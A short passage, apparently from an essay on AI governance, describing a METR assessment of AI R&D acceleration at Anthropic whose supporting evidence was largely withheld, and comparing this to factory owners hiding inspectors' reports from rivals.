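The non-profit evaluator METR had unusually full access to Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because that evidence might help other developers move faster. The owners of self-replicating factories would have the same reason to keep inspectors' reports from their rivals, who would need those reports before they could safely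 hold back.
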